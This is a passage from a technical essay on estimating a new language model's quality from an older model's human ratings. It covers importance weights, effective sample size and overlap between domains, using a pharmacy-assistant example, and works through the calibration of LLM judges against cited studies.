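Chatterjee and Diaconis express the required sample size through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models is the average log-weight of the new model's own answers:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence $D$ of the new model from the old one is zero if the models are identical and positive otherwise. With many requests, one averages $D$ over them. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that importance sampling needs roughly $e^{D}$ samples, and that this many is enough, provided the log-weights of the new model's answers stay close to their average. A typical answer from the new model then has a weight of about $e^{D}$, so the old model gives it about $e^{D}$ times less often. With far fewer old answers than that, the sample probably contains nothing that resembles the new model's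 usual output.

Under the assumptions of the length calculation, $D$ is half the variance of the log-weight:

| Tokens | Variance of log-weight | ESS as share of data | KL divergence $D$ | $e^{D}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 2 | 14% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 2.5 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0000002% | 10 | 22,000 |

A useful margin of error takes considerably more samples than the threshold in the last column. If the log-weights typically differ from their average by $s$, the threshold is uncertain by a factor of roughly $e^{s}$, which is about 9 at 500 tokens. The ESS column gives a more pessimistic estimate based on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, which *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) links to the worst-case error. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that planning by variance can demand far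 more samples than necessary. By either measure, the number of samples required grows exponentially with length.

Dividing by the total weight does not lower the threshold, and it can hide the failure. Suppose nearly all the old model's answers lack a warning and nearly all the new model's have one. A small sample may contain no answers with a warning, in which case the normalised estimate is that exactly 100% of the new model's answers lack one. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that an error of this kind is likely whenever the sample is well below the threshold. Before normalising, the team could detect the failure because the weights would average much less than 1.

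For rare misbehaviour, the threshold depends on how often the old model misbehaved in the same way. The relevant divergence is from the new model's misbehaving answers to all of the old model's answers. If the new model invents a drug interaction in one answer out of 10,000, and the old model did so in one out of 100 with similar wording, the threshold is about 100 old answers, whereas 10,000 fresh answers from the new model would contain one case on average. If the old model did it once in a million answers, the threshold is a million. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) gives the same sample size for rare events and describes how the estimates behave below it.

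### Conversations and per-step weights

In a conversation, the weight is a product over all the assistant's replies. The probabilities of the customer's messages cancel as long as customers would respond the same way to the same history. Ten replies of 50 tokens are therefore as hard to reweight as one answer of 500 tokens.

If raters scored every reply, the team can get a more precise estimate by weighting each rating only by the ratios up to and including that reply, because later replies cannot affect the rating. Under the same assumptions, the effective sample size (ESS) is 61% of the data for the first reply, 8% for the fifth and 0.7% for the tenth.

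Using the ratio for the current reply alone would keep the ESS at 61% throughout, but it would instead estimate how well the new model continues conversations that the old model had led. If the old assistant never asked about other medicines, the estimate covers only conversations in which nobody asked. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, note the same limit for single tokens, where the ratio corrects the probability of the next token but not of the text before it.

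*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the weights become for agents that shop on a website, answer questions by searching, or act in simulated households and laboratories. It compared a logged agent with a differently trained one that took a random action half the time. The log-weight of a whole episode reached a magnitude of 18 to 35, depending on the task, and 35 corresponds to a factor of about $10^{15}$.

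Liu and colleagues then used the weights to rank agents, usually five versions of one agent with different shares of random actions. Over six comparisons, the rank correlation between the weighted estimates and the agents' real scores averaged −0.61. Normalising the weights raised the average to 0.48, but the correlation was zero in both household comparisons, where a single episode held nearly all the weight. They attribute some of the positive correlations to ties among numbers too small for the computer to store. The scores came from the tasks, not from human raters. Five versions are also too few to measure a correlation precisely, so these results are less certain than the finding about the size of the weights.

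### What preference tuning does to the weights

Reward-based preference tuning usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the model as it stood before tuning. For each request, it maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

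$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$. If the old ratings are of the reference model's answers, each answer's weight at the optimum is therefore $e^{R/\beta}/Z(x)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the rewards of two answers to the same request differ by one unit, their weights differ by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-unit difference means people prefer the higher-reward answer only 73% of the time.

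For a given request, the variance of the log-weight is the variance of the reward divided by $\beta^2$. If rewards are normally distributed over the reference model's answers with standard deviation $s_R$, the ESS is a share $e^{-s_R^2/\beta^2}$ of the data. With $\beta=0.1$, that is 37% for a standard deviation of 0.1, 1.8% for 0.2 and 0.01% for 0.3. A reward difference of 0.2 between two answers means the better one is preferred 55% of the time, which raters would hardly notice. A weaker penalty (smaller $\beta$) lets tuning change the model more, which makes the old ratings less useful for judging the result.

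At the exact optimum, an answer's length affects its weight only through the reward. If all rewards lie within one unit of each other, no two weights for the same request can differ by more than a factor of 22,000, even for very long answers. Real training stops short of the optimum and also shifts token probabilities in ways unrelated to the reward, so length becomes a problem again. A developer who tunes with this penalty has to estimate $D$ anyway, and $e^{D}$ gives a quick indication of whether reweighting the reference model's ratings is worth trying. DPO builds on the same relation, using $\beta$ times the log-ratio as its reward. There is no such bound when the ratings come from an unrelated older model, because no penalty kept the new model close to it.

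### Getting the probabilities

Computing answer weights requires both models' probabilities for existing text. Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer these probabilities for their chat models at the time of the study. Among companies that host open models, they found only one reliable service, Fireworks AI.

To test the numbers they could obtain, they also ran the same model twice with the same instructions but different random seeds, then computed weights from one run to the other. Every weight should have been 1, for an effective sample size (ESS) of 100%, but the ESS was 26%. For three policies that did differ from the original, it was below 1%. Possible causes include differences in how the service split text into tokens and small variations between runs. Stabilising the weights raised the ESS but did not produce reliable rankings in their benchmark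 of 13 estimators.

Research on training has traced part of this error to the common practice of generating text with one program, built for speed, and recomputing its probabilities with another. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two for the same model weights. The average difference was small, but for extreme tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1.0, which means the token's probability differed by a factor of about 2.7. The programs use different low-level code, and the number of requests processed together can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounded sum. These errors multiply over the tokens of an answer, just as real differences between models do.

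The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected parts of the network. A tiny numerical difference can change the selection. In one such model, Yu and colleagues measured an average squared token ratio of more than 20, although it would be exactly 1 if the two programs agreed. A few tokens caused most of this. If $p$ is the recomputed probability of a token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for it, the ratio is

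$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

The same $\varepsilon$ changes the ratio a lot when $p$ is small but barely when $p$ is near 1. Yu and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, so the cap is tighter for tokens the model was confident about. Their method gave the best average results on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they trained. In evaluation, a cap would cause the same kind of bias as clipping request weights.

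A team that expects to reuse its ratings can avoid the mismatch by storing each token's probability when the old model generates it. It can also use a program designed to give identical numbers each time. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces one such program, VeXact, which uses the same code for generation and training and fixes the order of the arithmetic. The stored probabilities must also reflect the sampling settings. If the old model always chose its most likely token, it had only one possible answer to each request, and reweighting cannot account for any others.

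### Evaluation from logged human feedback

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) adapted off-policy evaluation to human feedback in reinforcement learning, where people rate only some of an agent's behaviour. Its method reconstructs the missing feedback at each step. In 2024, Bhargava and colleagues applied the idea to language models, using lists of answers that people had ranked by preference.

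They made the problem easier by giving each request a fixed set of candidate answers and rescaling each model's probabilities to add up to 1 over that set. They also found a way to reduce the variance. Ordinary weighting asks whether the old model put people's favourite answer first, then multiplies by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole ordered list. Their alternative gives the new model partial credit, equal to its probability of putting the favourite first:

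$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\nu(S_i\mid x_i)}{\nu_0(S_i\mid x_i)}\;\pi(a_i^*\mid S_i,x_i)$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of answers shown for request $x_i$, $a_i^*$ is the favourite, and $\nu$ and $\nu_0$ are the probabilities that the new and old models would produce that set, in any order. Three answers drawn from seven candidates can form 210 ordered lists but only 35 sets. If people see all seven, there is only one possible set, so its weight is always 1.

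Bhargava and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset made for training on AI feedback, with seven answers to each prompt from various language models. They treated Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, as the old model and moved the new one gradually from Phi-3 to Meta's Llama 3. Ordinary weighting had the largest errors for every list length. Weighting by sets had the smallest errors when lists had more than two answers. With two, the direct method did well because the top two answers were usually nearly evenly matched, so a constant prediction of 0.5 was nearly right. The experiment shows that weighting can work on a short list of answers, but it did not test open-ended generation, since neither model had to write anything.

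OTROPE, the 2026 method from Xiang and colleagues, is the closest successor for evaluation, and it does not use token probabilities. It embeds the rated old answers and a set of fresh answers from the new model, each together with its request. It then weights the old answers so that their points would have to move as little as possible in the embedding to match the new ones. The rating of an old answer can therefore inform the estimate for a new answer that rephrases it, even if the old model would almost never have used the new wording. OTROPE applies the weights to a judge's errors, not directly to the ratings.

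Xiang and colleagues also prove that when nearly all the probability ratios used as weights are close to zero, the weighted correction is usually negligible and the estimate keeps the judge's bias, but occasionally a huge weight throws the estimate far off. OTROPE avoids these problems but assumes that the judge's errors change smoothly across the embedding. Liu and colleagues point out that two texts that differ only by a negation can lie close together in an ordinary embedding. A pharmacy example would be "take this with warfarin" and "do not take this with warfarin".

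### Where the weights still work

Probability weights remain practical when the model has few choices. Suppose the pharmacy assistant decides whether to refer each customer to a pharmacist. The old model refers 20% of customers and the new one 40%, regardless of what they ask. The weights are 2 for a referral and 0.75 otherwise, and the ESS is 80% of the actual sample size. The old model must still write the text that follows each decision, because these weights correct only for the decision.

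Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied this approach to a health coach. They kept the language model fixed and evaluated rules for choosing a tool (web search, code, email or none) and a style (concise or detailed), only eight combinations. They capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. They had to use classifiers to estimate the old system's choice probabilities, and the estimates for tools were off by about 0.16 on average. If the true probability of a choice is 0.32 and the estimate is 0.16, its weight is twice what it should be.

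Ozolcer and Bae estimated that always using a tool gave the best overall score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one, though the intervals overlapped. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, however, estimated satisfaction was 1.4 standard deviations lower when a tool was always used. The data came from seven students and 280 rated replies, so each of the four user groups contained very few people, and manageable weights could not make up for the small sample. Ozolcer and Bae also evaluated each turn separately and do not claim to have estimated a rule's effect on whole conversations.

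Longer answers are feasible if the models are nearly identical, as they might be after a brief round of further tuning. With a variance of 0.0001 per token, which means typical differences of 1%, the ESS is still 95% at 500 tokens. Numerical error can easily exceed differences this small, so the team should first compute the old model's weights against itself and check that they are all close to 1.

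## Overlap between the old data and the new domain

Reweighting redistributes ratings that a team already has. If nothing in the source data resembles some part of the target, no choice of weights can make up for it. Overlap is the condition that excludes this case. With requests from $p$ and answers from $\pi_0$ in the source, and requests from $q$ and answers from $\pi$ in the target, it requires

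$$q(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)>0\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;p(x)\,\pi_0(y\mid x)>0$$

Any request that can occur in the new domain must also be possible in the old data, but the reverse isn't required. For example, chat users may ask for poems that no pharmacy customer wants, and the ratings of those poems get a weight of zero. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* gives the same one-way condition for medical treatment, where whatever can happen under the new treatment rule must also be possible in the observed data.

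Requiring only a positive probability is too weak in practice, because it allows even a weight of 10,000. Many analyses therefore assume strict overlap, meaning that no weight exceeds a fixed number $B$. In the running example, $B$ is 6, the weight of a dosing request.

### Structural and practical failure

Suppose one pharmacy request in ten concerns the customer's own prescription record, which the pharmacy's system attaches to the message. The chat service has no such records, so its data could never include such a request, however many ratings the team collected. This is a structural failure of overlap, which clinical researchers also call deterministic. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives an example from stroke care. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke do not get clot-dissolving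 drugs, so a registry of ordinary care cannot show how the drugs would affect them.

In a practical failure, the requests can occur in the source but are so rare that a sample may miss them. If one chat request in 2,000 concerns a child's dose, a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. Collecting more chat ratings would eventually solve this, but it wouldn't help with the prescription records.

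The team may not be able to tell from the sample alone which failure has occurred. If a kind of request never appears among 1,000 old examples, its true share of the source could still be as high as about 0.3%. If it makes up 10% of the target, its weight would then be at least 33. So the team has to use what it knows about how the old data was produced.

*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* treats an effect as undefined for people who could never receive the treatment, such as a hysterectomy for someone born without a uterus. At the pharmacy, however, customers will ask about their records and the assistant will answer, so those answers do have an acceptance rate, and a few ratings from the pharmacy would give a first estimate of it.

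### Why more features make overlap harder

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a tradeoff in studies that compare treated and untreated people. Recording more about each person makes it more plausible that the analyst has left out nothing important, but it also makes treatment easier to predict, which reduces overlap between the two groups. The same tradeoff applies to ratings of text, because the team will find fewer close matches in the source data as it includes more of each conversation.

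D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show how severe the demand becomes. A one-sided version of their argument starts from any numerical feature $g$ of a request:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[g]-\mathbb{E}_p[g]\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}_p[(w-1)(g-\mathbb{E}_p[g])]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[(w-1)^2]}\;\,\mathrm{sd}_p(g)\;\le\;\sqrt{B-1}\;\,\mathrm{sd}_p(g)$$

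The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because the weights average 1 and none exceeds $B$, so their mean square is at most $B$. If there are $d$ uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, applying the inequality along the line joining the two domains' means shows that the means are at most $\sqrt{B-1}$ apart. The average difference per feature is therefore at most $\sqrt{(B-1)/d}$. With $B=6$, this bound is 0.58 standard deviations for 15 features and 0.08 for 768, a common embedding size.

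Small differences therefore add up across features, just as they do across the tokens of a long answer. Suppose that the 768 features are independent and normally distributed, and that the pharmacy's mean differs from chat's by a tenth of a standard deviation on each. A classifier that used one feature would pick the right domain 52% of the time. With all 768, it would be right 92% of the time, and the ESS would be $e^{-7.68}$, or 0.05%, of the number of ratings. The domains would still overlap in the exact sense, because any point can occur in either.

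The result is weaker when features are correlated. If a few causes, such as topic and formality, drive most of the features, then 768 features behave like far fewer. D'Amour and colleagues show that the limit on the average difference stays above zero as features are added only if nearly all the variance lies in a fixed number of dimensions. Embeddings may come close to meeting this condition, but raw wording doesn't. Afrin and Shihab's classifier used the words alone to tell source questions from target questions almost perfectly.

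A classifier can distinguish the old data from the new domain very accurately even when the old data covers the whole domain. If pharmacy-like requests made up 1% of a broad chat dataset, and the pharmacy received nothing else, a classifier could reach an AUROC of 0.995. The dataset would still cover all of the pharmacy's requests, and each relevant rating would get a weight of 100. A team with 10,000 ratings would have about 100 useful ones, and a team with 500 would have about five.

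### What to do about uncovered requests

If the other three kinds of request keep their proportions within the remaining 90% of the pharmacy's traffic, the average becomes

$$V = 0.9\times 0.73+0.1\times r_4,\qquad 0\le r_4\le 1$$

where $r_4$ is the unknown acceptance rate for questions about prescription records. The data allow any value of $V$ from 0.657 to 0.757. Weights affect only the first term, so no weighting narrows the range.

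**Reporting the range** needs no further assumption about record questions. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, derive bounds of this kind for treatment effects, with a width proportional to the uncovered share of the population. They also provide confidence intervals to account for sampling error. In the running example, sampling error with 1,000 ratings widens the pharmacy's range to roughly 0.61 to 0.80. More chat ratings would shrink it towards 0.657 to 0.757 but no further. The range may still be enough to decide whether to launch. A launch bar of 0.60 is met and a bar of 0.85 is missed, whatever $r_4$ is. With a bar of 0.70 and precise estimates for the other kinds of question, the launch depends on whether raters accept at least 43% of the answers about records.

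**Dropping the uncovered requests** gives 0.73 again, but only for the 90% of traffic that remains. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) made this practice, known as trimming, systematic by working out which part of a population allows the most precise estimate. They found that, for many distributions, dropping everyone whose estimated probability of treatment is below 0.1 or above 0.9 comes close to the best rule. The result is more precise but describes a different population, so a report should name the population it covers.

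That rule can fail badly on language-model data because the classifier's probability that a request comes from the target depends on how many requests the team pooled from each domain. With 1,000 chat requests and 5,000 from the pharmacy, the probability is 0.97 for dosing questions and 0.91 for technical ones, so the rule would drop both. Only everyday requests would remain, and the estimate would be 0.90. High-dimensional text makes the rule drop even more data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if a classifier can be right 99% of the time, at most 10% of the pooled sample can satisfy the rule.

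An estimate from trimmed data applies to the deployment if the deployment is limited to the same kinds of question. The pharmacy could launch the assistant for the three covered kinds of question and pass questions about records to a pharmacist. *Effects of projected increases in heat exposure on linguistic development* similarly limited its question by leaving out extreme temperature rises whose effects could not be estimated from its data.

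**Comparing in a coarser space** can restore overlap, or appear to. If the team files questions about records, the fourth kind, under "technical", the estimate is 0.737. If it files them under "dosing", the estimate is 0.707. Either choice reduces the range to a single number only because the team assumes that the assistant handles these questions as well as it handles the others in the group.

Methods that use embeddings can also assume overlap without making it obvious. The basic weighting problem in OTROPE, the method from Xiang and colleagues, requires every new answer to get its correction from rated answers but leaves the weights of the rated answers free. The solution that minimizes the total distance therefore assigns each new answer to its nearest rated neighbour, even if that neighbour is far away. A team should inspect these distances along with the estimate, because they show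 how far the corrections were extrapolated.

**Extrapolating with a model** means predicting $r_4$, for example with a judge. If the team predicts from the judge's scores that 70% of the answers about records are acceptable, the estimate is 0.727. If the team trusts that prediction to within 15 points, the range is 0.712 to 0.742. D'Amour and colleagues explain that an assumption about outcomes can replace overlap. For example, if a treatment has the same effect on everyone, overlap in part of the population is enough. Here, the team must assume that the judge's average error is the same for prescription records as for chat, which it cannot test with the chat ratings.

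### Bounding a classifier's errors

Between allowing any value and trusting one prediction lies a restricted worst case. In 2023 Rosenfeld and Garg proposed such a bound, Dis², for classifiers. It could apply to a judge that labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable. The method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. If the true labels are no more hostile to the first classifier than the critic is, and the labelling rule is the same in both domains, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

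$$\text{target error}\;\le\;\text{source error}+(d_T-d_S)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

where $d_T$ and $d_S$ are the critic's rates of disagreement in the target and source, and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the sample sizes. Suppose a judge errs on 10% of the source answers, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the source and 20% of the target. With 1,000 examples from each domain and $\delta=0.01$, the judge's target error is at most 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.11, or 39%.

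Mishra and Liu (2025) noticed in *ODD* that these instructions conflict where the domains overlap, since the critic has to agree and disagree on nearly identical examples. This makes the critic more pessimistic than necessary. Their overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) multiplies the reward for disagreeing on a target example by a domain classifier's probability that the example comes from the target. The critic can then concentrate its disagreement where there is no evidence from the source. The method additionally assumes that, within the overlap, the classifier being evaluated errs no more often in the target than in the source.

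Mishra and Liu tested ODD on ten image benchmarks and one set of online comments. The table gives results for models trained without domain-adversarial methods, which make the two domains' features look alike. A bound is valid if the predicted accuracy does not exceed the true accuracy.

| Method | Average error of predicted accuracy | Valid predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold (Garg and colleagues) | 6.6 points | 29% |
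| Dis² | 15.3 points | 99% |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% |

The confidence threshold estimates the accuracy itself, so even an unbiased version would overestimate it about half the time. It did so 71% of the time, which makes it a poor guide for a cautious launch. ODD's bounds were tighter than Dis²'s but less reliable. With domain-adversarial training, only 73% of ODD's bounds were valid, compared with 75% for Dis². Such training can discard information that the classifier needs in the target domain while making the domains appear to overlap. Any embedding that hides the differences between domains carries the same risk. Mishra and Liu leave language models to future work, so there is no evidence yet on how loose the bound would be for generated answers.

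### Why a healthy effective sample size does not prove overlap

The ESS depends only on the weights of source examples, so it doesn't reflect kinds of question that the source data lacks. When questions about records make up a tenth of the pharmacy's traffic, the correct weights for the other three kinds all fall by a tenth, and the ESS stays at 350. The average weight before normalising falls from 1 to 0.9, which is a sign of the missing questions, but with 1,000 ratings that average has a standard error of about 0.04. Self-normalising the weights removes the sign.

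Smoothing can also raise the ESS without adding information. Landesberg and Narayan smooth answer weights by fitting curves that rise or fall with the judge's score. They then blend these with equal weights to minimise variance. For a model that differed from the old one only in its instructions, this raised the ESS from 0.6% of the sample to 95.4%.

In the earlier example, dosing answers had a weight of 0.375 without a warning and 3.5 with one. If the judge gives both kinds the same score, smoothing replaces both weights with their average over the old answers, which is 1. The ESS rises from 39% to 100%, but the estimated acceptance rate falls from the correct 0.75 to 0.50, the old model's rate. Smoothing on the score is harmless only if the score captures everything about an answer that affects its rating.

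The inequality from D'Amour and colleagues' argument limits how much correction nearly equal weights can make. For ratings $r$ and normalised weights,

$$|\text{weighted average}-\text{plain average}|\;\le\;\mathrm{sd}(r)\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{\text{ESS}}-1}$$

At an ESS of 95.4%, the square root of 1/ESS − 1 is 0.22. Chat ratings have a standard deviation of 0.35, so weights with this ESS could lower the source average of 0.855 by at most 0.22 × 0.35 = 0.077, to 0.778. The pharmacy's true figure in the original example is 0.73, so any weights with an ESS this high give an estimate that is too high.

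### The coverage-limited bound

Landesberg and Narayan derived a lower bound on the standard error after smoothed weights had failed to rank models reliably in their benchmark. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a region of requests and answers that contains a share $\alpha$ of the target and a share $\beta$ of the source. The weights in $\mathcal{T}$ must average $\alpha/\beta$, so their mean square there is at least $(\alpha/\beta)^2$. Since the region holds a share $\beta$ of the data, it contributes at least $\alpha^2/\beta$ to the mean square of all the weights. If the rating of any given answer in $\mathcal{T}$ has a variance of at least $\sigma^2$, then

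$$\text{SE}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta\,n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how uneven the weights are within $\mathcal{T}$.

To apply the bound, they choose a region of answers typical of the new model. The region includes every answer whose surprisal (average negative log-probability per token under the new model) is below the 90th percentile for the new model's own output, which fixes $\alpha$ at 0.9. Target-typicality coverage (TTC) is the share of old answers that fall in this region, and it estimates $\beta$.

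Take 1,000 rated answers, $\sigma=0.4$ and a TTC of 19%, the value for the larger model in the benchmark. Ignoring unevenness, the standard error is at least $0.4\times0.9/\sqrt{190}$, or 0.026. Rating 1,000 fresh answers would give about 0.013. Poor coverage by itself therefore only doubles the error, but the factors that Landesberg and Narayan report are much larger:

| New model, compared with the old one | Raw ESS | Smoothed ESS | TTC | Factor from coverage, $0.9/\sqrt{\text{TTC}}$ | Reported factor |
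|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different random seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Same model, different instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 1.3 | 60.5 |
| Same model, told to be unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 1.8 | 37.6 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 2.1 | 23.8 |

If the reported factors follow the formula, nearly all of the inflation comes from uneven weights inside the region. Among the three models that really differ from the old one, the model with the best coverage has the worst factor. This weakens the explanation that weighting fails because the old model rarely gives typical answers. The first row suggests that unreliable token probabilities may also have made the weights more uneven.

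The bound also applies only to the true weights. Equal weights have a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ from rating noise, which can be well below the bound, but they estimate the old model's average. Smoothing the weights can therefore reduce the standard error below the bound, but it introduces bias. If raters always agree about some answer in the region, $\sigma$ is zero and the bound is trivial.

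Coverage becomes a severe limit for long answers. Landesberg and Narayan simulated sequences whose exact weights they knew. For medium and large model changes, TTC fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400, and the error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to 0.5.

They advise against relying on old logs when TTC is below 0.70, a threshold they set for about 5,000 answers and a difference between models of 0.02. In their benchmark, only the old model with a new seed was above the threshold. The rest were below 0.50, so any threshold between 0.50 and 0.79 would have sorted the models the same way. The right threshold also depends on the sample size because the bound contains the product $\beta n$. A TTC of 0.07 with 50,000 answers gives the same coverage term as 0.70 with 5,000.

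### Diagnostics and their blind spots

Another check is whether each target request lies in the convex hull of the source requests, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If it does, the prediction for that request interpolates between known cases. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) attributes the check to King and Zeng and notes that data with even a moderate number of features rarely pass it.

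| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rated examples of each kind of target request | Few or none | Differences within a kind, such as children's doses |
| Average weight before normalising | Well below 1 | Any gap, if the fitting method forces the average to 1 |
| ESS and largest weight | Low ESS, or one dominant weight | Requests absent from the source, and corrections that smoothing has removed |
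| Domain classifier's probability for each target request | Close to 1 | A rare new kind that a crude classifier overlooks |
| Convex hull | Target requests outside it | Empty areas inside the hull |
| TTC | Too low for the sample size | New kinds of request, and uneven weights among typical answers |
| Judge scores outside the range seen in rated data | More than about 5% of target answers | New kinds of request whose answers get ordinary scores |

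TTC does not detect new kinds of request because it measures how predictable an answer is given the request. It can also be high merely because the old answers are bland. For example, short stock refusals may have low surprisal under the new model even if that model rarely refuses.

The team can also read some of the target requests. A random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including a kind of request that makes up 10% of the traffic, but only a 39% chance of including one that makes up 1%. Starting with the requests that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target is a more efficient way to find rarer kinds. Many of these requests will stand out for harmless reasons, such as a greeting, but a person can usually tell that apart from a new kind of question.

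## Predicting the missing ratings with a judge or reward model

No chat rating resembles the pharmacy's questions about prescription records, but the team can still put those questions to the assistant and have a judge score the replies. The direct method does this for every kind of request. It draws requests from the target, generates the model's answers, scores them and averages the scores:

$$\hat V_{\text{direct}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i,y_i),\qquad x_i\sim q,\quad y_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)$$

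Here $f$ is the predicted rating. The requests and answers already come from the right distributions, so the estimate needs no weights and, as Landesberg and Narayan stress, no overlap. Its accuracy depends entirely on the scorer, which has to correctly rate answers that may be unlike any in the rated data.

In the running example, suppose a judge labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and passes 92% of everyday answers, 85% of technical ones and 70% of dosing ones. The direct estimate for the pharmacy is 0.20 × 0.92 + 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.819, but the true rate is 0.73. On chat, the judge's average is 0.892 and the human average is 0.855. The overestimate grows from under four points on chat to about nine at the pharmacy because the judge is most lenient on dosing questions and the pharmacy gets more of them. Judging 100,000 pharmacy answers would cut the standard error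 to about 0.001 but would not reduce this bias.

### Calibrating the judge on source ratings

The simplest correction subtracts the judge's average error on chat from its pharmacy average, which gives 0.78. A calibration curve varies the correction with the score. Landesberg and Narayan fit one by isotonic regression, which picks the curve with the smallest squared error among those that never fall as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the rated answers by score, and wherever a higher-scored group has a lower average rating than the group below it, it merges the two and gives both their joint average. The predictions then have exactly the same average as the ratings on the source data.

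If the judge scored every everyday answer 0.92, every technical answer 0.85 and every dosing answer 0.70, the curve would map these scores to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, and the pharmacy estimate would be exactly 0.73. Real scores separate the three kinds of answer less clearly, and pass or fail verdicts barely distinguish them. Suppose the judge passes 99% of acceptable answers of every kind, 29% of unacceptable everyday and technical answers, and 41% of unacceptable dosing answers, which produces the pass rates above. On chat, people accept 95% of the answers the judge passes and 8% of those it fails. Applying these two rates to the pharmacy's verdicts gives 0.79, which is too high because people accept 97% of the everyday answers that pass but only 71% of the dosing answers that do.

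The curve can also use features other than the score, such as the length of the answer. In the two-stage version that Landesberg and Narayan recommend, a smooth regression first combines these features with the score, and isotonic regression then maps the result to ratings. Length matters because judges often favour long answers. If a new model writes longer answers, a curve based on scores alone will overestimate their quality. In the example, adding the kind of request as a feature would bring the estimate to 0.73, although only 50 chat ratings would support the part about dosing.

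The curve is itself an estimate, and with few ratings it can contribute most of the variance. A confidence interval should therefore come from resampling the ratings and refitting the curve each time.

### The transport condition

Write $\mathbb{E}_T$ for an average over the target's requests and the model's answers to them. The residual of an answer is its human rating minus its predicted rating, $r-f$. Since $V=\mathbb{E}_T[r]$,

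$$V-\mathbb{E}_T[f]=\mathbb{E}_T[r]-\mathbb{E}_T[f]=\mathbb{E}_T[r-f]$$

The direct method is therefore off by the mean residual in the target. It is unbiased if and only if that mean is zero, which is the transport condition. The uncalibrated judge's mean residuals are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.20 for the three kinds of request. Weighted by the pharmacy's mix of requests, they average −0.089, the difference between 0.73 and 0.819. Isotonic regression makes the mean residual zero on the source data for any judge, so a zero there is no evidence about the target.

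The condition concerns only an average, so it can hold even when the judge misrates individual answers, because errors in opposite directions may cancel. An estimate that is right for pharmacy questions overall can therefore still be wrong for questions about dosing.

Landesberg and Narayan found that a judge's calibration can fail on a new model even when the prompts stay the same. They calibrated a judge on one model's answers and applied the curve to other models' answers, using GPT-5 ratings in place of human ones. The calibrated scores were far too generous for a model told to be unhelpful, with a mean residual of −0.31.

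A judge's skill at ranking answers does not guarantee transport either. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. If the judge scored every pharmacy answer 0.1 higher than an equally good chat answer, it would still rank the pharmacy answers just as well, but the estimated average would be 0.1 too high.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

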